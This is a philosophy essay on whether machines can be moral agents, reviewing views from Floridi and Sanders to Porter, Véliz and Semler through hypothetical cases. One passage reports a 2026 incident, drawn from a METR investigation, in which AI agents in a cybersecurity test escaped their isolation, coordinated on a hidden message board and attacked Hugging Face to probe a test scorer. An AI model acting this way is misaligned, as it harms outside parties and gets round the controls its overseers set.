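But the camera also would not show whether the killer murdered the patient or misread a label. Floridi and Sanders reply that intentions matter only later, when we ask about responsibility, and that we have no guaranteed access to them. Yet courts routinely establish intentions from indirect evidence. The two carers look alike if we leave intentions out of what we observe, but that is no reason to think intentions are irrelevant to moral agency.

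### Adding intention and responsibility

Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders's approach but asks for more. A robot is a moral agent, in his view, if it meets three conditions at a reasonable level of abstraction:

- It is autonomous, in the engineer's sense that no other agent or user directly controls it.
- We can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
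- It behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

A surgical robot that a doctor operates from another room fails the first condition. A robot nurse might meet all three. Suppose it turns a bedridden man every few hours without instructions, we can make sense of this only by saying it means to keep him well, and it stops recharging whenever he calls for help. Sullins would call this robot a moral agent even though it is not a person.

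Sullins also denies that a moral agent needs free will. The logician Selmer Bringsjord used a robot called PERI, which either holds on to a globe or drops it, to argue that a robot only does what its program or some random factor determines. Sullins answers that culture, education and brain chemistry shape what people do, so the same argument would rule out moral agency in humans.

A mosquito fails the third condition because it shows no understanding of responsibility to anyone, so Sullins's account works better for mosquitoes than Floridi and Sanders's does. But the word "only" in his second condition brings back the problem of levels. The man in bed may be able to explain the robot's behaviour only by its good intentions, while its engineer can explain all of it by the code.

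The third condition is the closest to Sense-2, but it concerns how the robot behaves. Whether the nurse meets Sense-2 depends on whether it comes when the man calls because he needs help, or for a reason unrelated to his needs. Sullins also says that robots that meet his conditions would have moral rights. This claim about moral patients needs a separate argument, because the robot's diligence does not show that anything could be good or bad for it.

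Sullins's example of a guide dog raises a similar problem. He thinks a good guide dog deserves moral praise, for two reasons. The less controversial one is that something that performs its function well shares in the value of the actions it makes possible, but by that standard a white cane deserves praise too. The other reason is that the dog has desires and a well-being of its own. That distinguishes it from the cane, but it would also distinguish it from most robots.

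### Moral roles without moral agency

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, thinks we can describe what machines contribute to good and harm without calling them moral agents. The sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that a speed bump and a police officer can enforce the same rule about driving slowly, and took this as a reason to treat both as agents. Brey replies that only the people who designed and installed the speed bump intended cars to slow down, since the bump itself has no intentions.

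He proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or influences people's moral behavior. Moral factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is a positive, intentional factor in road safety. A pothole that slows drivers down is a positive, accidental one, and oil that somebody pours on the road to make cars skid is a negative, intentional one. A malarial mosquito is a negative, accidental factor in a child's health.

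Brey's structural ethics is a method for studying how such factors combine, judging the result and recommending changes. His example is a surveillance camera system. How well it protects people's privacy depends on the software, the operators, the rules they follow and who else has access to the recordings. An investigator can find the weak point and fix it without deciding whether any part of the system is an agent.

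Brey objects to the wider concept of a moral agent partly because it hides a difference between people, such as a reckless driver, whom we can reason with, and things, such as a speed bump, which we can only build, alter or remove. Chatbots blur this difference, because users can often change what a chatbot does by giving it an argument. Brey could reply that the important difference was always the capacity for moral deliberation, and that giving way to an argument does not show that a system has it.

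His own concept is also limited because, unlike Sense-1, it does not distinguish things that pursue goals from things that don't. People, potholes and mosquitoes can all be moral factors.

Brey considers a future machine that can deliberate morally but cannot be responsible, because it lacks free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. Floridi and Sanders would call it a moral agent, since they have dropped responsibility from their definition. Brey finds this unsatisfactory because philosophers have traditionally tied moral agency to responsibility, and he suggests calling the machine a "quasi-moral agent" instead. If the machine's deliberation really let it act for moral reasons, Porter would call it a moral agent in Sense-2, though not a responsible one, so she and Brey might disagree only about the term.

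### Who is redefining the term?

Semler's three groups of theories help separate disputes about words from disputes about machines. She counts Moor as a separatist, because only his full ethical agents seem to be moral agents in the philosophical sense, and he does not think engineers should be trying to build those. She classes Floridi and Sanders as revisionists, along with later work by Sullins. Brey, in the accommodating group, keeps the traditional concept, denies that machines satisfy it and offers another way to describe their moral role.

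Floridi and Sanders call the surgery's filter a moral agent, Brey would call it a moral factor, and Moor might call it an implicit ethical agent if its designers had built in safeguards for medical letters. They may disagree only about words, as with the driverless car that drives competently but cannot be blamed.

Within the accommodating group, some disagreements are about what machines are or could be like, not just about whether to widen a term. Christian List argues that AI systems, if organised in the right way, could meet the same conditions for intentional action and responsibility that group agents meet, whereas Deborah Johnson holds that computers lack the mental states that moral agency requires.

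Semler thinks that revisionists often fail to justify redefining a term, though redefinition is not a mistake in itself. She is not persuaded that better technology alone brings artefacts closer to humans as moral agents, and borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison that learning to climb taller trees will not get us to the moon. She also warns that if "artificial moral agent" means one thing to engineers and another to philosophers, people will credit machines with moral agency that nobody has shown them to have.

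Floridi and Sanders want to change the concept of a moral agent because they think the traditional one makes it hard to study harm that many agents, some human and some artificial, cause together when none of them has individually done anything wrong.

### Harm that no single agent does

Floridi later develops this idea, which he calls distributed morality. Many small actions, each morally neutral or nearly so, can combine to produce something very good or very bad. Porter's Sense-3 describes this kind of case.

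Suppose 800 homes have car chargers that switch on when electricity is cheap. Each charger draws 2 kilowatts, and the wiring in each home can safely supply 7. At 11 p.m. the price drops, and all the chargers start at once. Together they draw 1,600 kilowatts through a transformer that cuts out above 1,500. The power fails, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home dies. If any one charger had stayed off, the others would still have drawn 1,598 kilowatts. At least 50 chargers would have had to wait to prevent the outage.

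Under Floridi and Sanders's threshold method, each charger passes when we test it against its home's 7-kilowatt limit, but the whole network fails when we test it against the 1,500-kilowatt limit. Both results are correct, and an engineer who inspected only individual chargers would never find the danger.

But we can see all this without calling a charger a moral agent. The electricity company could prevent another failure by making the chargers start at different times, which is the sort of rearrangement Brey recommends in his structural ethics. Some of the people involved may also not have acted neutrally, for instance if the manufacturer knew that hundreds of chargers would respond to the same price.

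Floridi goes further in a 2016 paper, where he describes being the causal source of such an outcome as a kind of responsibility and treats the source as morally answerable for it. If this applied to the chargers, he would be giving up the distinction that made the 2004 view plausible, between being accountable for the blackout (having produced it) and being responsible for it (having to answer for it).

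In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test caused harm together by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

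This fits Sense-3 if we count harm to the people who run or use Hugging Face. However, it is not a pure case of distributed morality, because the 700 agents coordinated and attacking a company's systems is not a neutral act even for one agent. The chargers did not coordinate, and none of them did anything wrong individually. Floridi's idea may apply better to the roughly 500 others on the board, if some of them passed on information that looked harmless on its own but helped the attack.

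METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. This finding concerns the behaviour's goal and does not show whether any agent could take the interests of the people at Hugging Face into account. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they could have recognised this without seeing a moral reason against it. One agent that stayed out described the activity as malicious, which is more suggestive of moral recognition, though it may have been repeating a phrase that usually goes with a refusal. The evidence is also limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

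The number of agents does not determine how any blame should be shared. Many of the agents were separate runs of the same models. Under Sense-3, it is reasonable to count each run as a participant, because each could add its own messages and actions to the attack. But if one of those models could be blamed, it would be unclear whether hundreds of agents were each a little to blame or a single agent was to blame hundreds of times over. If none of the models could be blamed, 700 participants would be no more blameworthy than one, and the only remaining candidates for blame would be the people who built the models and ran the test.

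## What would it take for a machine to act for moral reasons?

Two pharmacists each receive a prescription that would put an elderly man on a second blood thinner. Ines refuses to fill it because the combination could make him bleed to death. Colin refuses because an inspector is visiting this week and he doesn't want trouble. Both do what morality requires, but only Ines does it for moral reasons. If the inspector cancelled, Colin would fill the prescription, but Ines would still refuse.

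Suppose a dispensing machine blocks the same prescription because its software lists pairs of drug codes that must never be dispensed together, including these two. The man is as safe as he would be with Ines. But the machine's refusal depends only on the codes, so if the manufacturer gives one of the drugs a new code and nobody updates the list, the machine will dispense both. A new label might fool Ines too, but she would stop as soon as someone told her it was the same drug, because she was worried about the bleeding.

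A better machine might hold information about how each drug affects blood clotting, estimate the risk to this patient, and change its decision when the information changes. It is harder to say what, if anything, this machine lacks. Some philosophers think correct behaviour is enough. Others also require mental states, a concern for other people, or the capacity to feel.

### Is correct behaviour enough?

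Porter cites Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who worked on several early machine ethics prototypes, as examples of practitioners who judge whether a machine is a moral agent by whether it acts correctly. This standard is easy to apply because we can test what a machine does. The patient also benefits from a correct refusal, whatever produced it.

But a childproof cap also keeps tablets away from a toddler, and nobody thinks the cap is a moral agent. The Andersons could reply that a moral agent must act correctly in a wide range of situations, including new ones. That requirement would exclude the cap and probably the table of codes, but meeting it would not show that a machine acts for moral reasons. A long record of right answers can have other explanations, as when a student copies from a gifted neighbour all year.

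Wallach and Allen place systems along two dimensions instead of giving a simple yes or no. Autonomy is how far a system operates without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity is how far it responds to morally relevant features of a situation. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has some ethical sensitivity but hardly any autonomy.

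A system has only "operational morality" if its ethical behaviour comes entirely from its designers' choices, as with the table of codes. It has "functional morality" if it can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them, as the better dispenser might. Full moral agency lies further along the same continuum. Wallach and Allen grant, for the sake of argument, that machines lack something that full moral agency requires. They argue that we can still talk about artificial moral agents, because there are steps short of full moral agency.

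Their scale is useful for engineers, who need to know how much a machine will notice and how much supervision it needs. It is less useful for finding out why an agent acts. Colin works without supervision and is excellent at spotting dangerous prescriptions, so he scores as high as Ines on both dimensions. But this week they refused for different reasons, which neither dimension measures. Giving a machine more autonomy and sensitivity might therefore make it better at what Colin does without making it act for moral reasons.

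### Whose reasons are they?

Colin at least has reasons of his own, but a computer may not have any. In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson compares computers with the traditional account of moral agency and finds that their behaviour meets four of its five conditions. They fail the condition of having mental states. She adds that even if we could interpret some of a computer's states as mental, it would still lack "intendings to act", which she thinks arise from an agent's freedom.

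Johnson thinks computers' intentionality gives them a place in morality that natural objects such as rocks do not have. Intentionality here means being about something or directed at something. The dispenser's table is about drugs in a way that no pattern of cracks in a rock is. But it seems to be about drugs only because people set it up that way, just as a shopping list is about groceries only because a shopper uses it to list them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, in contrast to the original intentionality of the shopper's own thoughts.

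The philosopher Thomas Powers replied in 2013 that a computer could have intentional states of its own. He agrees that the words on a screen get their meaning from people, but he thinks a computer could also have internal states that represent the world and cause its behavior, and that these states could be its reasons. He relies on the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of operations on structured representations. If human beliefs work this way, it is hard to see why a machine could not have beliefs too.

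Powers considers the objection that nobody would find a reason by examining a computer's hardware. He answers that nobody would find one by examining neurons either, yet we still explain people's actions by their reasons. He also considers the worry that a computer's representations come from its programmers, and replies that a child gets its DNA from its parents and much of its outlook from its upbringing, yet still has reasons of its own.

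The comparison with children shows that reasons can be an agent's own even if they come from outside, but not that any computer has made the same transition. For that we need an account of how a borrowed meaning becomes the system's own. Porter finds one in a 1985 paper by William Bechtel, who argued that information has meaning for a system when the system uses it to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. The table of codes fails this test because the machine never does anything to keep the codes in line with the drugs. A dispenser that followed up its patients, found that it had underestimated their bleeding and corrected its estimates might pass.

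John Searle's Chinese Room is the standard objection to claims like Bechtel's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, looks up incoming Chinese symbols in a rule book and sends out the symbols it prescribes. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand the conversation. Bechtel's condition excludes the man as Searle describes him, since he never uses the symbols to find his way around anything. Philosophers still dispute whether a system that did use symbols this way would understand them for that reason.

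Some philosophers would drop the requirement of mental states. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that it runs into the problem of other minds, because we cannot observe anyone else's inner states, and he proposes a functional account instead. But a condition can matter even when we cannot check it directly. The safety of well water depended on whether it carried cholera even when people had no way to tell. We also have indirect evidence about other people's reasons. For example, we can tell Ines from Colin by what they do when the inspector stays away.

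### What Porter finds missing

Porter takes the main arguments for artificial moral agency in order of how much they require and asks whether each yields an agent in Sense-2. She begins with Floridi and Sanders's argument, which she calls the source-of-moral-actions argument. She rejects it because it fails the mosquito test.

Powers demands more, and Porter groups his argument with similar ones from Sullins and Kenneth Himma. She sets it out like this:

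1. Autonomous systems can have internal intentional states.
2. These states are the systems' reasons for acting.
3. An agent's reasons for acting cause its actions.
4. An agent whose reasons cause its actions is acting from its own reasons.
5. An autonomous system that acts from its own reasons, in ways that have morally relevant effects on moral patients, is a moral agent.

She accepts the first three premises for the sake of argument, so her objection differs from Johnson's. She objects that premise 5 mentions the effects of the action but not what the reasons are about. Suppose the better dispenser has an internal state that amounts to the goal of keeping its recorded error rate low, and blocks the prescription because of it. The state is the machine's own, it causes the refusal, and the refusal saves the man's life. But the reason is not about the man's life. Porter thinks Powers's conditions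 include the mosquito for the same reason.

This is not quite fair to Powers, who also says that an agent must represent moral patients in its thinking if they are to figure in its reasons. He could amend premise 5 so that the reasons have to be about the patient. That might exclude the mosquito, which can find a sleeper by warmth and smell without representing anyone. A cat stalking a fledgling would be harder to exclude, because it plausibly does represent the bird, and what it wants is very bad for the bird. But the cat does not treat the bird's suffering as a reason against hunting it, so Powers would also have to say how the patient's interests enter into the reason.

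Porter next considers Wallach and Allen, whom she takes to argue that a machine which monitors and assesses its effects on moral patients acts *as if* it were a moral agent, and is therefore a functional moral agent. She points out that "as if" is ambiguous. A flight simulator behaves as if it were a plane but never leaves the ground, whereas an artificial heart behaves as if it were a heart and really does pump blood. The dispenser's assessment of risk can possibly support Sense-2 if it does the same job in the machine's behaviour that Ines's concern does in hers, but not if it is like the simulator.

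One objection is that a machine only carries out its program and so cannot have any motive of its own. Porter answers that designers of learning systems leave much of the behaviour open and provide a capacity to adapt. This answers the complaint that the programmers decided everything, but behaviour that nobody decided on in advance need not be a response to a reason. The designers of a slot machine, for example, do not choose its next result. Porter admits that much depends on how closely the machine's assessment has to match the human kind.

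She also discusses Mark Coeckelbergh, who defends what he calls virtual moral agency. He argues that we treat other people as moral agents because of how they appear to us when we deal with them, and that future machines might appear to us in the same way. He is probably right about how we form such judgements. But Colin's customers mistakenly think that he cares about them, so appearing to be a moral agent can only be evidence of being one.

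### Porter's argument from altruism

Porter's own proposal, which she calls the argument from other-regarding function, looks for behaviour that would *imply* that a machine was acting for moral reasons. Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett took a similar indirect approach to intelligence and to beliefs. The behaviour she chooses is altruism that costs the altruist something. Her premises are roughly these:

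1. An autonomous system has a goal or a set of goals.
2. It could learn, in its environment, to subordinate that goal in order to help a moral patient meet what it perceives as her goal.
3. If it did this in the right conditions, it would be acting morally.
4. An agent that can act morally is a moral agent.

A system that behaved this way would therefore be an artificial moral agent. Porter claims only that such a system is physically possible. She accepts that it might be beyond today's technology and would be a "thin and bloodless" kind of moral agent.

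The first premise depends on a distinction between two goals. One, which Porter calls goalH, is the goal that people have for the machine, such as driving to the supermarket without a collision. The other, goalA, is the machine's own objective or reward function. Designers choose goalA so that the machine will achieve goalH by pursuing it, but the two goals are different, just as a salesman's commission is different from his employer's profit.

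Someone might object that goalA belongs to the designers, not the machine. Porter replies that if her employer set her the goal of making 100 widgets a day, it would be her goal. The comparison is imperfect because an employee accepts the target for further reasons, such as needing the wages, and can resign. Her other comparison is better, because eating is a goal we have without choosing it.

Porter needs goalA because altruism, in her sense, involves a sacrifice, so the machine must have something to lose. If any behaviour that served someone else's interests counted as altruism, a dispenser that worked properly would be an altruist. Porter intends altruism that involves a sacrifice to be sufficient for moral agency, but not necessary. She does not say that acting for a moral reason always involves a sacrifice, and it would be wrong to say so, since Ines loses nothing by refusing to fill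 the prescription.

Her example is a driverless car called Myrtle, which is taking its owner, Jacinta, to the supermarket. Its cameras detect a woman lying on the pavement beside a pushchair and three small children. Myrtle leaves the route it has calculated to be the safest and best, stops beside the woman and calls an ambulance. These actions lower its score on goalA.

For Porter, the car must have picked up this behaviour while in use rather than been trained to do it, for instance by detecting a pattern in how people put aside their own plans to help others. It must also be able to detect what people need and evaluate whether they are getting it, and it must not do so by accident. She admits that such a car would be extremely hard to build.

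For some support, she cites Peter Danielson, who in 1992 made virtual robots play games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Robots that cooperated and reciprocated did better than uncooperative ones. However, Porter points out that the robots did not learn to cooperate, because Danielson programmed them to do so.

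### Is it still altruism if it pays?

Danielson's result also creates a difficulty for Porter. If helping others benefits the helper in the long run, a machine that helps may not be giving anything up.

Suppose Myrtle scores 10 points for arriving at the supermarket on time and 6 for arriving late, so that stopping for the woman costs 4 points. Other drivers see it stop and afterwards give way to it more readily, which is worth 1 extra point on each of its next ten trips:

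net effect of stopping = (10 × 1) − 4 = +6

A car that calculated far enough ahead would stop because stopping raises its score. Now suppose that the other drivers are less impressed, and their courtesy is worth only 0.2 points a trip:

net effect of stopping = (10 × 0.2) − 4 = −2

The same car would now drive past. The woman needs help just as badly as before, so her need was not what made the car stop.

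Porter expects this objection and replies that the car is still responding to a moral patient's needs, to its own short-term disadvantage. She adds that an act can be altruistic even if it also benefits the altruist, as when people gain from cooperating.

People do gain from it, but the gain is often not their reason, even if it explains how they came to care. Ines may be able to care about strangers only because caring about others helped her ancestors survive. But when she looks at the prescription, she is thinking about the man's bleeding, not her descendants.

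A machine could be like Ines in this respect. Past rewards might have shaped the car's tendency to stop for people in trouble, and it might keep stopping for them when it no longer gains anything. Porter would do well to rely on this version of her second premise. But she also describes systems that "might calculate" that falling short of goalA now will bring them closer to it later, and such a system is like Colin. The better version also has a problem, because Porter wants the car to keep learning while in use. If goalA drives that learning, it will tend to eliminate any habit that repeatedly loses points. The habit of stopping for people in trouble would then last only if the learning was imperfect or if something other than goalA maintained it.

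### From helping to helping for a reason

The third premise is the step from altruistic behaviour to acting morally. Porter thinks that if Myrtle behaved as described, we would have to infer that it had at least rudimentary intentional states, including an intention to help. She supports the premise with David Wong's account, on which morality functions to make social cooperation possible and to help individuals flourish. Wong was writing about people, and Porter extends his account to agents in general. A helpful car could improve relations between people and machines while serving its own goals, so it would fit both functions.

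She also defends the premise against debunkers, who say that evolution fully explains our apparently moral behaviour without any need for moral truths. She replies that behaviour can have an evolutionary explanation and still be moral. If the debunkers are right, human moral agency is in the same position as the machine's.

That may be a good answer to someone who doubts that anybody acts morally, but it does not help with the doubt about Myrtle, which is whether the car stopped because the woman needed help. The words "in order to help" in the second premise could describe either the result of stopping or the car's purpose in stopping. If they describe only the result, the premise is easier to believe, but the car might have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a rule about pushchairs near the kerb. If they describe the purpose, the third premise is very plausible, but the second assumes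 the kind of reason we were trying to establish.

Porter could reduce this problem by requiring the right pattern of behaviour over many cases. We could see whether Myrtle stops for a shop-window dummy or a man sunbathing on the grass, whether it stops for someone sitting upright but clutching his chest, and whether it drives on when paramedics are already there. If it got them all right, a rule about pushchairs would no longer explain what it did, and we would have good evidence that it was tracking people's needs.

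Porter's argument excludes mosquitoes because they have not learned to put anyone else first, and they do not perceive others' needs and adjust to them.

Porter gives learning considerable weight because she thinks picking up a behaviour unprompted is closer to grasping a reason than following explicit training is. Yet a toddler who comforts a crying friend out of untaught sympathy seems to have a better claim to be acting for a moral reason than a dog who has learned that lying next to a crying owner earns him a biscuit. The important part appears to be perceiving the need and responding to it. Learning is useful mainly as evidence, because a response that nobody built in is less likely to be a mere copy.

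### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Myrtle presumably feels nothing when it sees the woman on the pavement. Porter allows that her artificial moral agents would lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning there would be nothing it is like to be one. Sentience is usually narrower and covers only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental processes, whether or not it feels like anything.

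Philosophers imagine a zombie, a being that is exactly like a person but has no experiences. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and screams, but it feels no pain. Véliz (2021) uses this idea in *Moral zombies* to argue that a moral agent must be sentient. In her view, algorithms are functional moral zombies, and they are neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack sentience.

Véliz argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it on someone. If an algorithm feels nothing, its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Véliz concludes that something that cannot feel cannot value anything, and therefore cannot act for moral reasons.

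The better dispenser might contain a list that gives a fatal bleed a weight of 900 and a ten-minute wait a weight of 2. If a technician swapped the numbers by mistake, the machine would let people bleed to death to keep the queue short, and would do so just as reliably. That someone could alter the weights does not prove much, because a brain injury can also change what a person cares about. The more troubling thought is that neither outcome mattered to the machine before or after the swap.

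The step from not feeling to not valuing is the weakest in Véliz's argument. At the end of a double shift, Ines may feel nothing about the man whose prescription she is refusing. She still refuses it because he could bleed to death, and it would be odd to say that exhaustion has stopped her valuing his life. Véliz could reasonably reply that Ines has felt pain and pleasure at other times and knows what they are like. But then valuing requires only having felt something in the past, and we need to know what that past experience contributes.

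### Acting and having moral concepts without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent does not need phenomenal consciousness. She imagines a team that can give a robot every sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and asks whether the robot could still be a moral agent. She argues that it could by examining four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness. Her claim is about what is possible, so it does not depend on whether any existing machine has the four capacities.

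On the standard theory, acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires or intentions. Semler points out that someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. The leading theories explain belief in terms of inner representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, and none of these has to involve feeling. Intentions need not involve feeling either, since intending to do something is largely a matter of having a plan.

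Desires are a harder case, because wanting something often does feel like something. But a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any particular feeling. Semler also notes that a popular theory defines desires as states that combine with beliefs to produce action. Pleasure-based theories do tie desire to feeling, but Semler replies that satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and a cause is distinct from its effect.

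This reply is too quick, because being disposed to feel pleased might be part of wanting something, even though the pleasure comes later. Similarly, a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, and although the breaking is distinct from the fragility, we could not explain fragility without mentioning breaking. The teacher might count as wanting the marker only because she would be pleased to find one, or at least pleased if the lesson went well.

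The second capacity Semler requires is having moral concepts. She thinks toddlers lack them and so are not moral agents, whereas Porter thinks very young children can act for moral reasons. Myrtle could pass Porter's test without a concept of wrongness, but Semler's robot would need moral concepts. It would have to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions, for example, and use its concepts in new combinations. If it could think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

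Semler argues that a robot without feelings could have a concept of pain, even though this looks like the concept it would be least able to have. She says we have two ways of thinking about pain, one that comes from having felt it and one that we use when someone else is in pain. Her robot would have the second. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

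Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind person with a device that identifies colours by their light frequencies. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people can, but not those that depend on how colours look, such as why blue is calming. Semler answers that it would be far too strict to say that the blind woman has no concept of red. She could also learn that blue calms people and find out how it affects the brain.

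Semler is right that an incomplete concept is still a concept, but it works better for some purposes than for others. The blind woman could use her device to sort laundry by colour, but we might not ask her to judge a painting. Someone who agrees with Véliz can accept that the robot has a concept of pain and still claim that moral agency is more like judging a painting than sorting laundry.

### Responding to reasons and understanding them

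Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose a short way home would injure a bystander and a longer way would injure nobody. An agent must be able to recognize that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the short way, and choose the longer way because of it. The agent would also choose differently if the facts were different, for instance if the bystander had already left.

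A robot could notice people's pain from their expressions, brain activity or words. Semler thinks it could treat that pain as a reason in the same way it treats anything else as a reason. If it believes that helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right, it acts for a moral reason when it helps. Morality might be too complicated to write down as rules, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser maintain, but Semler replies that this would be a problem for programming by rules, not for agents without consciousness.

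According to Véliz, an agent must also "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler agrees that people often do, and that this helps them act well and quickly. But she asks us to imagine a woman who weighs the right considerations and changes her mind when the facts change. If we then discovered that no feelings had influenced her decisions, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring moral reasons. This seems correct, and it means that Véliz's best case rests on whether agents understand moral reasons, not on how they respond to them.

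Someone could follow a moral rule book, weigh each reason correctly and act accordingly without understanding why any of it matters. Semler therefore treats moral understanding as a separate capacity. She uses Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words and reach conclusions about similar cases, and none of these abilities appears to require feelings.

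Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires affective empathy, using psychopaths as evidence. She thinks they are good at representing what other people feel (cognitive empathy) but do not share those feelings (affective empathy), and that this explains their moral failures. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or they may fall short of moral agency because of other problems, such as poor self-control. Neither explanation is obviously better than Aaltola's, but while they remain possible, the case of psychopaths cannot settle whether moral agency requires affective empathy.

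Semler mainly argues that understanding always goes beyond our own experience. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. We understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though we cannot imagine what its pain is like. Having been sad does not teach anyone what depression is, and a depressed person might fairly object to a friend who assumed that it did.

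Véliz thinks it is enough to have a sense of what pleasure and pain are, without having experienced every kind of suffering. Semler asks what so little experience could do. A defender of Véliz's view would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt pain helps with the rest of morality. This is a good challenge, because having felt pain does not obviously help anyone see why it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has since died.

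Semler's examples are less persuasive than her challenge, because everyone in them is conscious. A woman who has never been a refugee has probably been cold, frightened and a long way from home. The examples show that moral understanding does not require any particular experience, but not that it is possible without any experience at all. Semler acknowledges that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is to some extent speculative.

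She concludes that she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. They could answer that the burden belongs to anyone who proposes a kind of moral agent that nobody has ever met, so arguing about the burden of proof does little to help either side.

### What it is to want someone to be well

Véliz also thinks that feeling motivates us. When we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us to act or to hold back. Semler replies that many people do the right thing for its own sake or for someone else's, rather than to feel good. Her robot could not imagine how others feel the way we do, but it could want them to be well. She suggests that it might have more desires for others than for itself, since satisfying its own desires would bring it no pleasure.

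Whether this reply works depends on what a desire is. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, then the weight of 900 in the better dispenser could be part of a desire that the man not bleed. The weight would also have to do the other things desires do, such as leading the machine to look for other ways to protect him when the usual way fails. But if wanting something requires being able to feel glad or sorry about how it turns out, the dispenser wants nothing, and the number is only an item on a list.

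We could find out whether Ines or Colin was acting for a moral reason by changing the circumstances, but we could not distinguish Ines from a zombie pharmacist that way. The zombie would refuse the prescription whenever Ines did, give the same explanation and apologise for mistakes in the same way.

The disagreement therefore also affects Porter's argument. Suppose Myrtle passed every test with dummies, sunbathers and paramedics, and kept stopping for injured people long after it had anything to gain. On Semler's view of desire, the car could be stopping because it wanted to help, although it would still need moral concepts and moral understanding to be a moral agent by her standards. On Véliz's view, the third premise of Porter's argument would be false, because neither the score nor the woman would have mattered to the car. It would have given up part of its score for the woman's sake only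 in the sense that she benefited.

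## Do today's AI systems act for moral reasons?

Several philosophers deny that any existing AI system acts for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for his sore knee. The chatbot replies that the combination could make him bleed and that a pharmacist could suggest something safer. A human adviser might give the same answer because the father could bleed. According to these philosophers, the chatbot does not give it for that reason.

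The core of such a chatbot is a large language model, a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its predictions. Then people rank different replies to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model until the second model scores its replies highly. This last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

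### Does the chatbot believe anything?

In January 2025 Semler argued that existing AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so cannot act intentionally, let alone for moral reasons. She argued that they lack these mental states under two popular theories of what such states are, without choosing between theories.

Interpretivism is Dennett's view about when to ascribe beliefs. Semler takes it to require that the ascription be useful for explaining and predicting behaviour. Being able to ascribe beliefs and desires is not enough, because we can also say that a volcano wants to spew lava. But the ascription need not be indispensable, since in principle we might explain what people do by their neurons. The alternative to ascribing beliefs is usually what Dennett calls the design stance, where we predict what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do, as we do with an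 alarm clock.

Semler thinks the design stance works better for chatbots. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may name a different object each time the user regenerates its final answer, which suggests that, unlike a human player, it did not choose an object at the start. She also cites McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models decode simple ciphers better when the hidden message is a common phrase than when it is an unusual sentence. We should expect this of a system that predicts likely text, but we would not have guessed it by considering what the system believes.

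These examples show that the design stance is good at predicting chatbots' characteristic mistakes. It is much less useful for predicting the answer about ibuprofen, because we can know that a chatbot will produce likely text without knowing which text is likely. If we instead assume that the chatbot has the information that ibuprofen and warfarin both make bleeding more likely, we can predict that it will also warn about aspirin, and that it will drop the warning if the father stopped taking warfarin last year. We also explain some human mistakes, such as misreading a word when tired, by how the brain works, without concluding that people have no beliefs.

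Semler's stronger objection is that chatbots are unstable and can give very different answers to slightly different prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein are sympathetic to the idea that language models have mental states, but they agree that this instability is the biggest threat to ascribing mental states to them on Dennett's theory. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs. Semler replies that ascribing a new set of beliefs for every conversation explains little. That is a good reply if the conversation is one question about ibuprofen, but a weaker one if an agent works on the same project all day, because the beliefs we ascribe to it in the morning may help us predict what it does in the afternoon.

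### Does it represent the world?

On the other theory, representationalism, mental states are internal representations of things in the world. Language models learn mostly from text, and Bender and Koller argued that nobody could learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people talking. The octopus can keep up small talk, but it fails when the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials at hand.

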